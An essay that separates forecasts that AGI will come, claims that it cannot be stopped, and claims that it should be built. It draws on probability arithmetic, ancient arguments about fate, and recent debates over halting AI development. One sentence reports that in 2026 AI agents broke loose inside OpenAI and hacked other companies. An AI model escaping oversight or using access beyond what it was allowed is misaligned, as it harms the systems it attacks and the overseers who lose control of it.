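# Will AGI be built, could it be stopped, and should it be built? Three claims often confused

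## Three different claims about the coming of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. People disagree about whether AGI will be built, whether anyone could prevent it and whether anyone should build it, and they often confuse these questions. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, notes that the heads of the leading AI companies accept that AGI could wipe out humanity, which raises the question of whether anyone should try to build it. Lovely reports that perhaps the most common reply is that AGI is inevitable because it is too useful not to build, and that if one laboratory refrains, a less responsible one will go ahead.

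The question was what people should do, but most of the reply is about what they will do. AGI's usefulness is a good reason to expect that people will want to build it, but it does not show that a law against building it would fail. The readiness of rivals limits what one laboratory can achieve by refraining, though all the laboratories together, or a government with authority over them, might achieve more. To justify building AGI, a laboratory still needs the moral premise of the replaceability argument, that it may do a dangerous thing because someone else would do it anyway, perhaps worse.

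The forecast claim is that someone will probably build AGI, by some date or eventually, based on how people are likely to act. The unstoppability claim is that no action open to a named person, company, state or group of states would prevent AGI. The endorsement claim is that people, or a given actor, ought to build AGI. The most disputed action is a halt, an enforced stop to developing AGI or systems beyond it. A slowdown is weaker because development continues, and so is a ban on deployment alone, because companies could still build systems they may not sell.

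Writers also differ over what AGI is. Lovely uses the term for the first human-level AI, and surveys of experts use their own definitions. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, writes mainly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning machines far more capable than people. The definition affects all three claims, because someone who defines AGI loosely enough can hold that it already exists, which leaves only more advanced systems to forecast, prevent or endorse.

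### The forecast as a weighted sum

Any forecast of AGI contains guesses about human conduct. Let c stand for a course of action that people might take, such as carrying on as they are, slowing research down or imposing a halt, and suppose that the list of courses covers every possibility without overlap. Then:

P(AGI) = Σ P(c) × P(AGI if c were brought about)

P(c) is the chance that people take course c. P(AGI if c were brought about) is the chance that AGI would come if they took it. A forecaster multiplies the two for each course and adds up the products.

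The forecast claim is about the total. The unstoppability claim is only about P(AGI if c were brought about). It holds for a given actor, or group of actors, when that probability stays near 1 for every course open to them, however likely they are to take each one. The formula doesn't cover the endorsement claim, because none of its terms measures whether AGI would be good or whether anyone has a right to build it.

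An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a halt, and the chance of AGI is 95% without a halt and 10% with one. The forecast is then 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.95, or about 91%. The forecast would be about the same in a world where the chance of AGI is 91% with or without a halt, although a halt there would make no difference to that chance.

| Invented figures | World where a halt works | World where a halt does nothing |
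|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI without a halt | 95% | 91% |
| Chance of AGI with a halt | 10% | 91% |
| Forecast | about 91% | 91% |

A forecast that AGI has about a 91% chance of being built does not show which of these worlds we live in, and a government deciding whether to act needs to know. Where a halt works, raising its chance from 5% to 50% lowers the forecast to 52.5%, and making it certain lowers the forecast to 10%. Where a halt does nothing, the forecast stays at 91% however likely a halt is. In the world where a halt works, the 91% figure is largely a guess that people will not impose one.

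For the same reason, someone who denies that AGI is unstoppable isn't thereby disagreeing with any forecast. Lovely responds to the exchange he describes in Obsolete by saying that technology comes from deliberate human choices and that no technology is inevitable. That could be true even if the chance of AGI is 91%. A campaigner who concludes from "we could stop it" that "it probably won't happen" makes the same mistake as an enthusiast who concludes from "it will probably happen" that "nobody could stop it".

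The two claims are linked in one way. If the chance of AGI is near 1 under every course of action, then the overall forecast, which is a weighted average of those chances, is also near 1. This assumes that AGI will come if nobody interferes. Someone could reject that assumption and hold both that no government can police AI research and that the research will never produce AGI. They might put the chance of AGI at 3% with or without a halt. No action would prevent AGI in that case, because it would be very unlikely to come anyway.

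P(AGI if c were brought about) can differ from how often AGI comes in the cases where people do bring c about. Suppose that governments would agree to a halt only after AI progress had stalled on its own. AGI would then seldom follow a halt, and halts would look effective even though they had no effect. The sum equals the forecast only when whatever leads people to choose a course does not also affect whether AGI comes in some other way. Otherwise the forecaster has to split the cases further, by whether progress has stalled, for example, and do the sum within each.

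Many other worlds lie between the two in the table. For example, a halt might cut the chance of AGI from 95% to 60%, in which case its arrival would be neither unstoppable nor under anyone's control.

### What "inevitable" can mean

The word "inevitable" adds to the trouble, since people use it for at least three distinctions that the formula keeps separate.

One distinction is between AGI being built eventually and AGI being built by a given date. Borretti points out that over the whole future of humanity almost anything will happen, including human extinction, so calling AGI "inevitable" without giving a date is a very weak claim. He objects when people go on to argue that since machines will surpass us eventually, we may as well build them now. He compares this to reasoning that since I will die someday, it might as well be today. He proposes specifying a number of years, so that something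 is "5-inevitable" if it is bound to happen within five years. He denies that AGI is inevitable within five years, or superintelligence within ten.

Simple arithmetic supports his complaint. If a halt had, say, a 2% chance of breaking down in any year, it would have about an 82% chance of lasting ten years and about a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. Whether it would probably succeed therefore depends on the period being considered. Two people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether AGI is "inevitable" if neither gives a date. Whether a delay of ten or thirty years is worth having is a separate question that depends on what people would do with the time.

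Whether AGI can be stopped also depends on who is trying to stop it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AGI has a 95% chance of arriving by some date. If one company gives up, the chance falls to 94%. If that company's whole country gives up, it falls to 85%, and if every state able to build AGI gives up, it falls to 10%. "We cannot stop this" is then close to true when the company's chief executive says it, doubtful when a legislator in that country says it, and false when all those states say it together. As with overfishing, "no one of us can prevent it" does not imply "we cannot prevent it". The replaceability argument relies on what a single actor can achieve, so it does not apply to a group that includes all the likely replacements.

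The necessary size of that group is a factual question, and Borretti thinks it is small. By his count there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in one city and each spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and only the United States and China are in the race. He argues that there was a better case for calling nuclear weapons inevitable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland once wanted them and even a country as poor as North Korea managed to build them. The concentration he describes is relevant to the unstoppability claim because fewer parties would have to agree to a halt. It is weaker evidence of whether those parties would want one, and it describes conditions in 2026, which could change if cheaper methods emerge.

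The remaining distinction is between a halt that would fail if people tried it and a halt that they could never agree on. A halt fails if companies evade it, for instance by moving abroad or working in secret. In the formula, P(AGI if c were brought about) then stays high when c is a halt. If nobody will ever agree to a halt, P(c) is near zero. In the world where a halt works, setting its chance at zero puts the forecast at 95%, even though a halt would still work if people tried it. People call AGI unstoppable in both situations, but different evidence is relevant to each. Whether a halt would hold depends on matters such as how easily inspectors can find a large computing site, while agreement depends on interests, trust and public opinion.

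A government may say that no treaty is possible when the main obstacle is its own refusal to sign. It is then presenting a decision as a prediction. The case is harder when each government would sign if it were sure the others would comply. Borretti discusses a familiar version of this case, the argument that if the West does not build superintelligence, China will. People who argue this way often compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Borretti answers that China can understand the danger as well as anyone, and that neither side has an interest in destroying itself. That is a fair reply to someone who shares his view of the danger, but a government that expects to control what it builds sees different payoffs and still faces the dilemma.

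### From "it will happen" to "nothing we do matters"

Suppose that someone will in fact build AGI. It can seem to follow at once that efforts to prevent it are a waste of time. The inference is very old. Aristotle remarked that if everything happened of necessity there would be no need to deliberate or take trouble, and later Greek philosophers worked the thought up into what they called the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all. Cicero gives it in *De Fato*, "On Fate", which he wrote after the death of Caesar and which H. Rackham translated in 1942. The example is a sick man:

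1. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". It can start instead from the premise that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity. People who don't believe in destiny can therefore fall for it too. A modern version replaces the recovery with the arrival of AGI, and the doctor with a treaty.

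The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC. He believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not answer the argument by denying that premise. Instead, he distinguished simple facts from complex ones. He thought it was a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, because that is fixed whatever Socrates does. It is a complex fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, because this cannot happen unless Laius sleeps with a woman. Similarly, it would be foolish to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. The patient's recovery may depend on the doctor's visit in the same way, in which case both are fated. Rackham's English word for such linked events is "condestinate".

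According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is exactly right as an answer to the claim of futility, since you may be fated to recover as a result of seeing the doctor. The entry says Chrysippus's reply seems to show that the version without fate is unsound too, but that it is not at all clear which step is wrong, and it refers readers to a 2020 paper by Justin Bledin on the logic of "whether or not" sentences. In terms of the weighted sum, though, the idle reasoner takes the total chance of AGI, which is high, and treats it as the chance under each separate course of action.

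The coming of AGI is a complex fact in Chrysippus's sense, because AGI will come, if it comes at all, through people who raise money, build data centres and train models. Saying that AGI will come whether or not anyone builds it makes no more sense than saying that Milo will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. A careful defender of the unstoppability claim means that enough other people will build AGI whatever a given actor does. That may be true, but it is a claim about rivals, incentives and the enforcement of rules, and the fact that AGI will come does not establish it.

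Carneades, a later head of Plato's Academy, thought the idle argument was careless and made a different argument against the Stoics, which Cicero also records. If every event has prior causes, he argued, then all events are linked, everything happens by necessity, and nothing is in our power. Since something is in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still disagree about whether free choice is possible if every event has prior causes. Either way, the worry applies equally to every choice, so it gives no reason to think AGI is harder to prevent than anything else.

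The idle argument often comes with a mistake about the word "necessarily." In *'The' Modal Fallacy*, the philosopher Norman Swartz (1993) illustrates it with his brother Paul, who has two sons. We naturally say that if a man has two sons, he has to have at least one. Paul has two, so it appears that he has to have at least one. But nothing obliged Paul to have sons. The necessity belongs to the connection between having two sons and having at least one, and English grammar moves it onto the statement that he has at least one.

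The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* puts the point in symbols. Here ☐ means "necessarily", ⊃ means "if … then", and P stands for "someone builds AGI". The formula ☐(P ⊃ P) is trivially true, since it means that, necessarily, if someone builds AGI, then someone builds AGI. It does not imply P ⊃ ☐P, which means that if someone builds AGI, then it was necessary that someone would. The entry applies this to an expanded version of Aristotle's example of two admirals on the eve of a sea battle. If it is true today that the first admiral will win, it follows only that he will win, quite possibly because of his plans. It does not follow, as the fatalist concludes, that he must win and that neither admiral's plans make any difference.

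Being confident about what someone will choose does not take away their choice either. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man knows before his wife orders that she will have the lemon pie, but nobody is forcing her to have it. Likewise, a well-founded forecast that AGI will be built can leave people free not to build it. The encyclopedia grants that we cannot change the future from what it is going to be, only from what it might have been. Chrysippus seems to have held something similar against the logician Diodorus, who taught that only what is or will be true is possible. According to Cicero, Chrysippus maintained that a jewel can be broken even if no one ever breaks it, and that Cypselus need not have ruled Corinth even though an oracle had foretold it a thousand years before.

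### Technological determinism

Some people think AGI is bound to come because they hold a theory of history called technological determinism, which says that technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what people choose, and shapes society as it develops. Few people call themselves technological determinists, and critics use the term mostly as a reproach, but the outlook is familiar. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer. According to the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement that wants faster technological progress, the engine of progress "cannot be stopped" (quoted in Lovely's Obsolete).

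In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) stated the view more carefully by asking separately whether technologies appear in a fixed order and whether a given technology imposes a particular kind of society. He answered yes to the first question, because each stage of technology needs the knowledge and industrial skill of the stage before. The steam-mill therefore follows the hand-mill, and nuclear power follows electricity. As evidence, he noted that several people often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology does not advance in great leaps (nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom), and that scientists can predict its general direction decades ahead. He did not regard this as proof, and he knew of no empirical studies of the question.

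His answer about society was more qualified. The hand-mill had suited craftsmen working at home, but the steam-mill needed workers who came to a factory and kept to its hours, and to that extent machines do constrain how people work. But he noted that the Soviet Union and the capitalist countries used much the same machinery, and he recommended what William James had called a "soft determinism".

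Heilbroner's fixed order of technological development holds only for societies that are interested in developing and applying productive technology, and he recognised that not all of them are. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, long before anyone used one in a mill. From such an order we can infer what has to come before AGI, but not that AGI has to come. Heilbroner's evidence about simultaneous invention does lend some support to the narrower claim that, if several groups are working at the same frontier, the withdrawal of any one of them will probably not hold the others back for long.

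Later scholars have divided technological determinism further. *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) reprinted Heilbroner's article among thirteen essays on how far technology determines a society's political, economic and cultural forms. In the same volume, the political scientist Bruce Bimber reserved the term "technological determinism" for the strict view that, given the laws of nature and the technology a society already has, only one future course is possible. A milder and more plausible version rests on competition. States and companies that pass up a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so the range of real options narrows over long periods, even though people keep making choices throughout. If that is right, it supports the claim that AGI can't be stopped much more strongly for single competitors than for all of them acting together, since an enforceable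 agreement among them would change the conditions of the competition.

People can also believe that AGI can't be stopped without holding any theory of history, for example because they think inspectors could never verify a halt. And people can expect AGI soon while rejecting both claims.

### How people combine the claims

Borretti describes several ways people combine these claims. An executive who thinks superintelligence is inevitable concludes that the company must build it first and build it well. Borretti says many people who work on AI safety believe superintelligence is inevitable and would be extremely desirable if it went right, so they look for ways to make it go right and do not consider stopping it. Borretti himself thinks superintelligence would lead to ruin and that people can and must prevent it.

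The endorsement claim often comes with conditions that a yes or no answer leaves out. Borretti quotes Nate Soares, a researcher who has campaigned for a halt, as saying that aligned superintelligence (one whose aims fit human interests) is the best hope for a flourishing future. A person can consistently want aligned superintelligence eventually and oppose every present attempt to build superintelligence. Accelerationists urge people to hurry AGI while holding that nobody can stop it, which makes sense only if people can still affect when it arrives.

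| Position | Will AGI probably come? | Is it unstoppable? | Ought people to build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationist | Yes | Yes, by anyone | Yes, and quickly |
| Company executive, as Borretti describes the type | Yes, and soon | Yes, at least by one company | Yes, this company should, and first |
| Safety researcher who takes AGI as given | Yes | Yes, in practice | Yes, if it can go right |
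| Resigned pessimist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Campaigner for a halt | Yes, unless people act | No, if the leading states act together | No, or not yet |
| Opponent of a halt who thinks one would work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sceptic who doubts that AGI is near or well defined | No | No | Often no |

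## The view that AGI is likely but could be prevented

Many people who campaign against AGI expect companies to build it soon if nothing changes, because the companies have the money and the intention and nobody is stopping them. But the campaigners regard the present course as a choice, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, few companies can afford them, and governments have authority over those companies. If AGI is as dangerous as the heads of those companies say it might be, governments have a strong reason to use that authority. In the weighted sum, these campaigners give AGI a high probability without a halt and a much lower one with a halt, and they try to make a halt more likely.

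### Grace on giving up too early

Much of the argument comes from Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. She was writing for people who already feared that AI might wipe out humanity but who, in her experience, dismissed slowing it down almost without thought. In her parody of the usual conversation, some people propose to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, since the task is important and they are extremely smart. They give up after fifteen years. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating a lot of people, and that they aren't delusional.

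Grace argues that researchers in alignment, the work of giving AI aims that suit people, apply a double standard. They put enormous effort into overcoming technical obstacles but treat the obstacles to a slowdown as a reason not to start. If Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, had taken the same attitude to technical work, she writes, he would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up. She finds it far from obvious that slowing AI is much harder than designing a safe machine that could take over the world before anyone builds a dangerous one.

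The comparison shows that people judged one plan more harshly than the other, but both plans could fail. Someone who is good at mathematics and bad at diplomacy has a reason to prefer alignment even if the two plans are equally hard.

Grace also suspects, though only as a weak guess, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited. They count a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all, call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects, and assume that no finite penalty could matter against the profits. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she described a related mistake while discussing whether AI systems will come to have long-term goals. People can easily notice one effect and assume that it will decide the outcome. Long-term goals may help animals survive, for example, but other effects matter too,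 such as people breeding cows because they taste good.

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution, and also mentions penicillin, which nobody was trying to slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay shows that a large potential benefit isn't enough to get a technology developed. This example is weaker evidence about AGI, because several rich companies are already pursuing AGI as hard as they can.

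Her other main point is that "slowing down" covers many ordinary measures, although she thinks people picture either terrorism or an implausible worldwide agreement. Her list includes persuading researchers and funders to work on something else, agreeing in advance when laboratories should pause, restricting the supply of chips, and publishing less. A journal could check a result and announce only that it exists, an idea she takes from the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to keep nuclear research from helping Germany in the 1940s. People could start several of these measures without a treaty. But most would slow AI without stopping it, so their feasibility is little evidence that a halt would hold.

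Grace argues that people can delay AGI, which is a more modest claim than that they can prevent it. She says that people probably won't avoid AGI forever and that huge efforts may delay it by only a couple of years, though she notes that regulation and public distaste often hold things back for much longer. She thinks even one year could be valuable, because safety research would continue and public opinion or relations between states might change.

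### The public campaigns

Lovely made the case to a wider public in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, July 2025). He argues that investors often, but not always, get what they want, and that governments also care about employment and social stability, which AGI could upset. He adds that political leaders can change their minds. Ronald Reagan firmly opposed nuclear disarmament until, in Lovely's account, a protest movement of millions changed his mind. Lovely thinks regulating the effort to build AGI is in many ways a smaller challenge than giving up fossil fuels, because fossil fuels provide 82% of the world's energy and nobody yet depends on AGI.

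He is right about dependence, but the two tasks also differ in how much partial success achieves. A climate policy that removes 90% of emissions is a great success, while a halt that closes 90% of AGI projects may only change who finishes first, because the remaining projects could still build it.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book whose title states their argument: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, and they call for an immediate halt to its development. The title is a conditional claim that leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence. A reader could accept the claim and still be confident that humanity will survive, because they believe nobody will be allowed to build it.

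On the book's website, *Can a technology really be stopped?* replies directly to the claim that AGI can't be stopped. It points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every American state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. It says that governments in many cases regulate technology far too much, but that it would be absurd to spare one that would kill everyone. The proposed ban could leave ChatGPT running and make exceptions for medical AI, depending on how well inspectors could verify that nobody was using the chips to develop more capable systems. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* adds that stopping might not be very hard, and that the main obstacle is that world leaders don't grasp the danger.

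These examples only partly support the claim that AGI could be prevented. Licensing exams for hairdressers make haircuts more expensive but do not prevent them. Uranium is a closer comparison, but governments kept that dangerous technology for themselves, and the authors argue that superintelligence would kill everyone even in government hands. They also say that people who think the race can't be stopped have simply failed to understand this danger. That may be true of some, but others agree that superintelligence would kill everyone and still doubt that inspectors could catch a secret project.

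Yudkowsky seemed close to sharing that doubt in 2022. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading. He argued that if the leading developers all refrained, weaker ones would build it later, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. His demand for a worldwide halt fits that exception, so he can make it without changing his mind about voluntary restraint.

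In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports going ahead. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the demand alongside leading experts' belief that superintelligence is less than ten years away.

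The prohibition covers superintelligence, not AGI as such. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The paragraph that accompanied the statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, defines it more strictly, as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Under either definition, the prohibition would still allow a company to build an AGI that only matched people.

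The signatories all support a prohibition now, but they also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio talks about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

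The calls grew more frequent after the summer of 2026, when, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, asked every country to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous lines of development, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. In November, *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) pleaded with developers to stop before reaching recursive self-improvement. A few days later, a Common Dreams headline, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026), paired the growing calls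 for a halt with a warning that superintelligence "is arriving".

### What a call for a halt assumes

Asking governments to halt AI development in order to prevent AGI or superintelligence makes sense only for someone who believes that a halt would make it less likely, at least for a time. People who make this request therefore can't consistently regard AGI as unstoppable by the governments they are addressing. They needn't think that a halt is likely, just as a doctor can sensibly recommend an operation that the patient will probably refuse.

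They can still accept the claim as it applies to a single company, or to a later date when the necessary chips and methods may be common. Miotti's phrase "while we still can" implies such a deadline.

An appeal to individuals to stop building AGI need not assume that AGI can be prevented. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with the advice that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should maybe stop. An engineer could take that advice because they think taking part is wrong, even if someone else would replace them immediately. So a person can urge engineers to resign while believing that AGI is unstoppable, as long as the reason for resigning isn't to prevent it.

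### Where the argument goes too far

People who deny that AGI is inevitable sometimes write as though they had shown it to be unlikely, but Lovely mostly avoids this. He grants in The Guardian that if humanity lasts for many millennia, nobody can know that it won't eventually build AGI, and he cares more about whether that happens in five, 20 or 100 years. He is less careful about his opponents when he says that people who call AGI inevitable are really saying that the popular will shouldn't matter. Some may mean that, but others expect public opposition to fail and regret it.

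Aguirre said that world leaders' calls for action at the United Nations in September 2026 should dispel the idea that "AI-driven dystopia and death are inevitable". Such calls may well make a halt more likely. But in the earlier invented example where a halt works, doubling its chance from 5% to 10% lowers the forecast for AGI only from about 91% to 86.5%. The leaders also weren't asking for a halt. More than 20 of them urged binding safety measures in a text titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

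It also doesn't follow from "we could stop AGI" that we should. An essay from the Hoover Institution agrees with Lovely that people still control what becomes of AI, but it concludes that they should think about how to use it, and it criticises him for setting machines against humans. The near-certain death that Yudkowsky and Soares predict would be an excellent reason to stop. Readers who think the danger is much smaller have to weigh it against the harm a delay would do, including by postponing any cures. Grace herself said she could go either way on whether slowing AI in the near term is a good idea, though she tentatively guessed that it is.

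Some readers accepted most of the arguments in her essay but still had doubts. One reviewer ranked it among the most important posts of 2022 and thought it had probably helped make slowing AI a much more common goal. But the reviewer saw technological progress as the main source of humanity's success, and so saw strong reason to be wary of stopping almost any technology. The arguments that were winning support for a slowdown, about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, would also count against many harmless inventions. The reviewer feared that people worried about extinction would ally with people who held these other concerns and begin to confuse the two sets of beliefs.

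Another reader agreed with Grace's particular arguments but slightly opposed a slowdown, citing objections from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. One was that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, so a dangerous system built afterwards could become powerful more suddenly. Another was that restrictions might bind companies that admit to building AGI and employ safety teams, but miss companies that say they are only making useful tools. Both objections are serious problems for the partial measures on Grace's list, but a halt that also covered chips and algorithms would largely meet the first, and rules based on what a system can do rather than what its maker calls it would help with the second.

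The hardest step in this view is from "people make technology" to "these people can agree to stop". Lovely ends his article with "We can choose otherwise", but no single body makes that choice. Grace complains about careless uses of "we", but she argues that coordination doesn't require a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, for instance, because almost nobody wants to. If building powerful AI would be bad for whoever built it, good information might be most of what is needed to stop them, but people would have to believe it. Grace found taxi drivers and other strangers quite ready to worry about AI, while one of her readers reported that friends and family thought the idea was crazy.

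Governments have not agreed so far. Aguirre's institute noted that, in the same week as the leaders' call, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did ask the UN Security Council for international cooperation, but on common testing standards and incident reporting. Trump's refusal is evidence that a halt is unlikely while he is in office, but not that one would fail if the United States joined it.

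Supporters of a halt also disagree about how to bring one about. Mowshowitz reports that the blogger Scott Alexander favours a global pause but opposes campaigns that mainly raise awareness and urge companies to stop on their own. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could limit what it would lose by going first if it stopped training new models, moved its staff to alignment and product work, and resumed if its rivals didn't follow. Irving doubts that companies would agree more readily to a conditional pause, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on game theory, which they tend not to do.

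## The view that AGI cannot be stopped

People who think nobody can stop AGI often agree on little else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has argued that AI could be catastrophic and that people can steer it but not halt it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, expect full automation whatever anyone decides, and they welcome it. Effective accelerationists think the laws of physics favour AGI. Most of the reasons these people give support the claim that someone will want to build AGI, and only a few bear on whether a worldwide halt would fail.

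### Amodei: unstoppable but steerable

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described AI progress as inexorable and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought people could still change the order in which companies build things, which applications they choose and how they release them.

The same essay contains a plan for slowing AI development. Amodei wanted democracies to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, which he thought could give them a lead of one or two years. They could then use part of that lead to learn how AI models work before building the most powerful ones. Without the restrictions, he expected the United States and China to reach that stage at the same time, and he thought rivalry would then make any slowdown essentially impossible. So in his view, whether a slowdown was possible depended on a policy that governments were free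 to adopt. One reader remarked that he had renamed an idea already familiar to AI safety researchers, a short pause at the right moment.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei returned to the question of whether AI can be stopped. He wrote about what he calls powerful AI, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. That would count as AGI on most definitions. He thought it might be only one or two years away, but allowed that it could take much longer. He was much more confident that people could not prevent it, and called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

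He argued that if one company refused to build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and the means of enforcement are lacking. He added that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He considered its creation "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor, or perhaps from the discovery of fire.

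These points support different claims. The points about companies and democracies are claims that particular actors cannot stop AGI, and they could both be true even if all the leading states together could stop it. The remark about fire is a forecast with no date. Amodei's point about authoritarian governments is mainly that they would never agree to a halt. Only the lack of enforcement, which he mentions in half a sentence, is a reason to think a halt would fail once everyone had agreed to it.

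Amodei did see "a path to a slight moderation". Democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment for a few years and use the time to build more carefully, while common rules restrained competition among their own companies. But this plan is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody could substantially slow AI. Export controls don't need the target country's consent, and Amodei says in a footnote that they appear to mostly work. Democracies could in principle use them to hold rivals back while also stopping their own AI development. This would not last forever, because the rivals would learn to make their own chips, and Amodei would object that they might then reach powerful AI first. That is a serious reason not to try it, but it doesn't show that trying would fail to delay AI.

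### Replies to Amodei

Mowshowitz replied to Amodei in a long review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, under the heading "Oh Well Back To Racing". He agreed with Amodei about export controls but was dismayed that the most responsible of the leading developers could offer only a slight moderation of a path that Mowshowitz thinks is likely to kill everyone. He noted that Amodei didn't discuss building the capacity to slow down later if needed. He guessed that Amodei felt unable to raise the subject in public, so he took the omission as only weak evidence of what Amodei believed. The reply mostly concerns what Amodei should ask for, and it gives little reason to think that authoritarian governments would agree to stop.

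Harlan Stewart disputed the factual claim more directly in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a discussion of the essay with the podcast host Liron Shapira. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work. He was responding to Amodei's statement that powerful AI emerges from data and "raw computation". Stewart said that the main ingredient of AI is advanced chips, which are extremely difficult to manufacture, and that proposals for a moratorium concentrate on controlling them for this reason. He said Amodei would be right if the ingredient were as common as water. MIRI had recently drafted a treaty for such a moratorium, and Stewart wanted Amodei to criticise its details instead of dismissing a pause in the abstract.

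Stewart also thought the word "untenable" could do harm. Early in the essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. Stewart replied that the same is true of telling everyone they cannot coordinate, because people who believe this will not try. He said international coordination might very well fail and that he was not optimistic overall, but was optimistic enough to think it worth attempting. Shapira, like Lovely, cared less about whether humanity builds AI eventually than about whether it takes two years or twenty.

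Stewart's other complaint, which Mowshowitz quotes, is about the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic's position was that people should act as though AI might prove very hard to make safe unless they had sufficient evidence that it would not. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger measures would need stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Stewart is right that these standards differ, but both are about what would justify stopping. Someone could accept the more cautious 2023 standard and still think a halt would fail.

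Another reader pointed out that Amodei treats uncertainty inconsistently. Amodei criticises people who predict from general principles that AI will turn against humanity, because AI systems have repeatedly surprised their builders. Yet he makes a confident prediction about diplomacy from general principles about rivalry and profit. The reader asked how Amodei knew that more evidence of danger, or a serious offer from a coalition of willing states, would not change what rival governments would accept.

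The same reader used figures from the research group Epoch AI to estimate what a freeze on computing power might achieve. The computing power used in developers' largest training runs grows by a factor of four or five each year, and better algorithms make it roughly three times as effective each year. If computing power grows by a factor of 4.5, effective computing power grows by a factor of about 13.5 a year, or about 450,000 over five years. If governments froze the size of the largest runs and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same increase would take about 12 years. This estimate depends on rough growth rates and on a freeze that works. A second reader doubted that a slowdown would hold for more than five to ten years, because developers could disguise AI systems by spreading them across many sites. Even this more pessimistic view implies a delay of several years, which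 would slow the technology substantially.

### From "untenable" to a call for a slowdown

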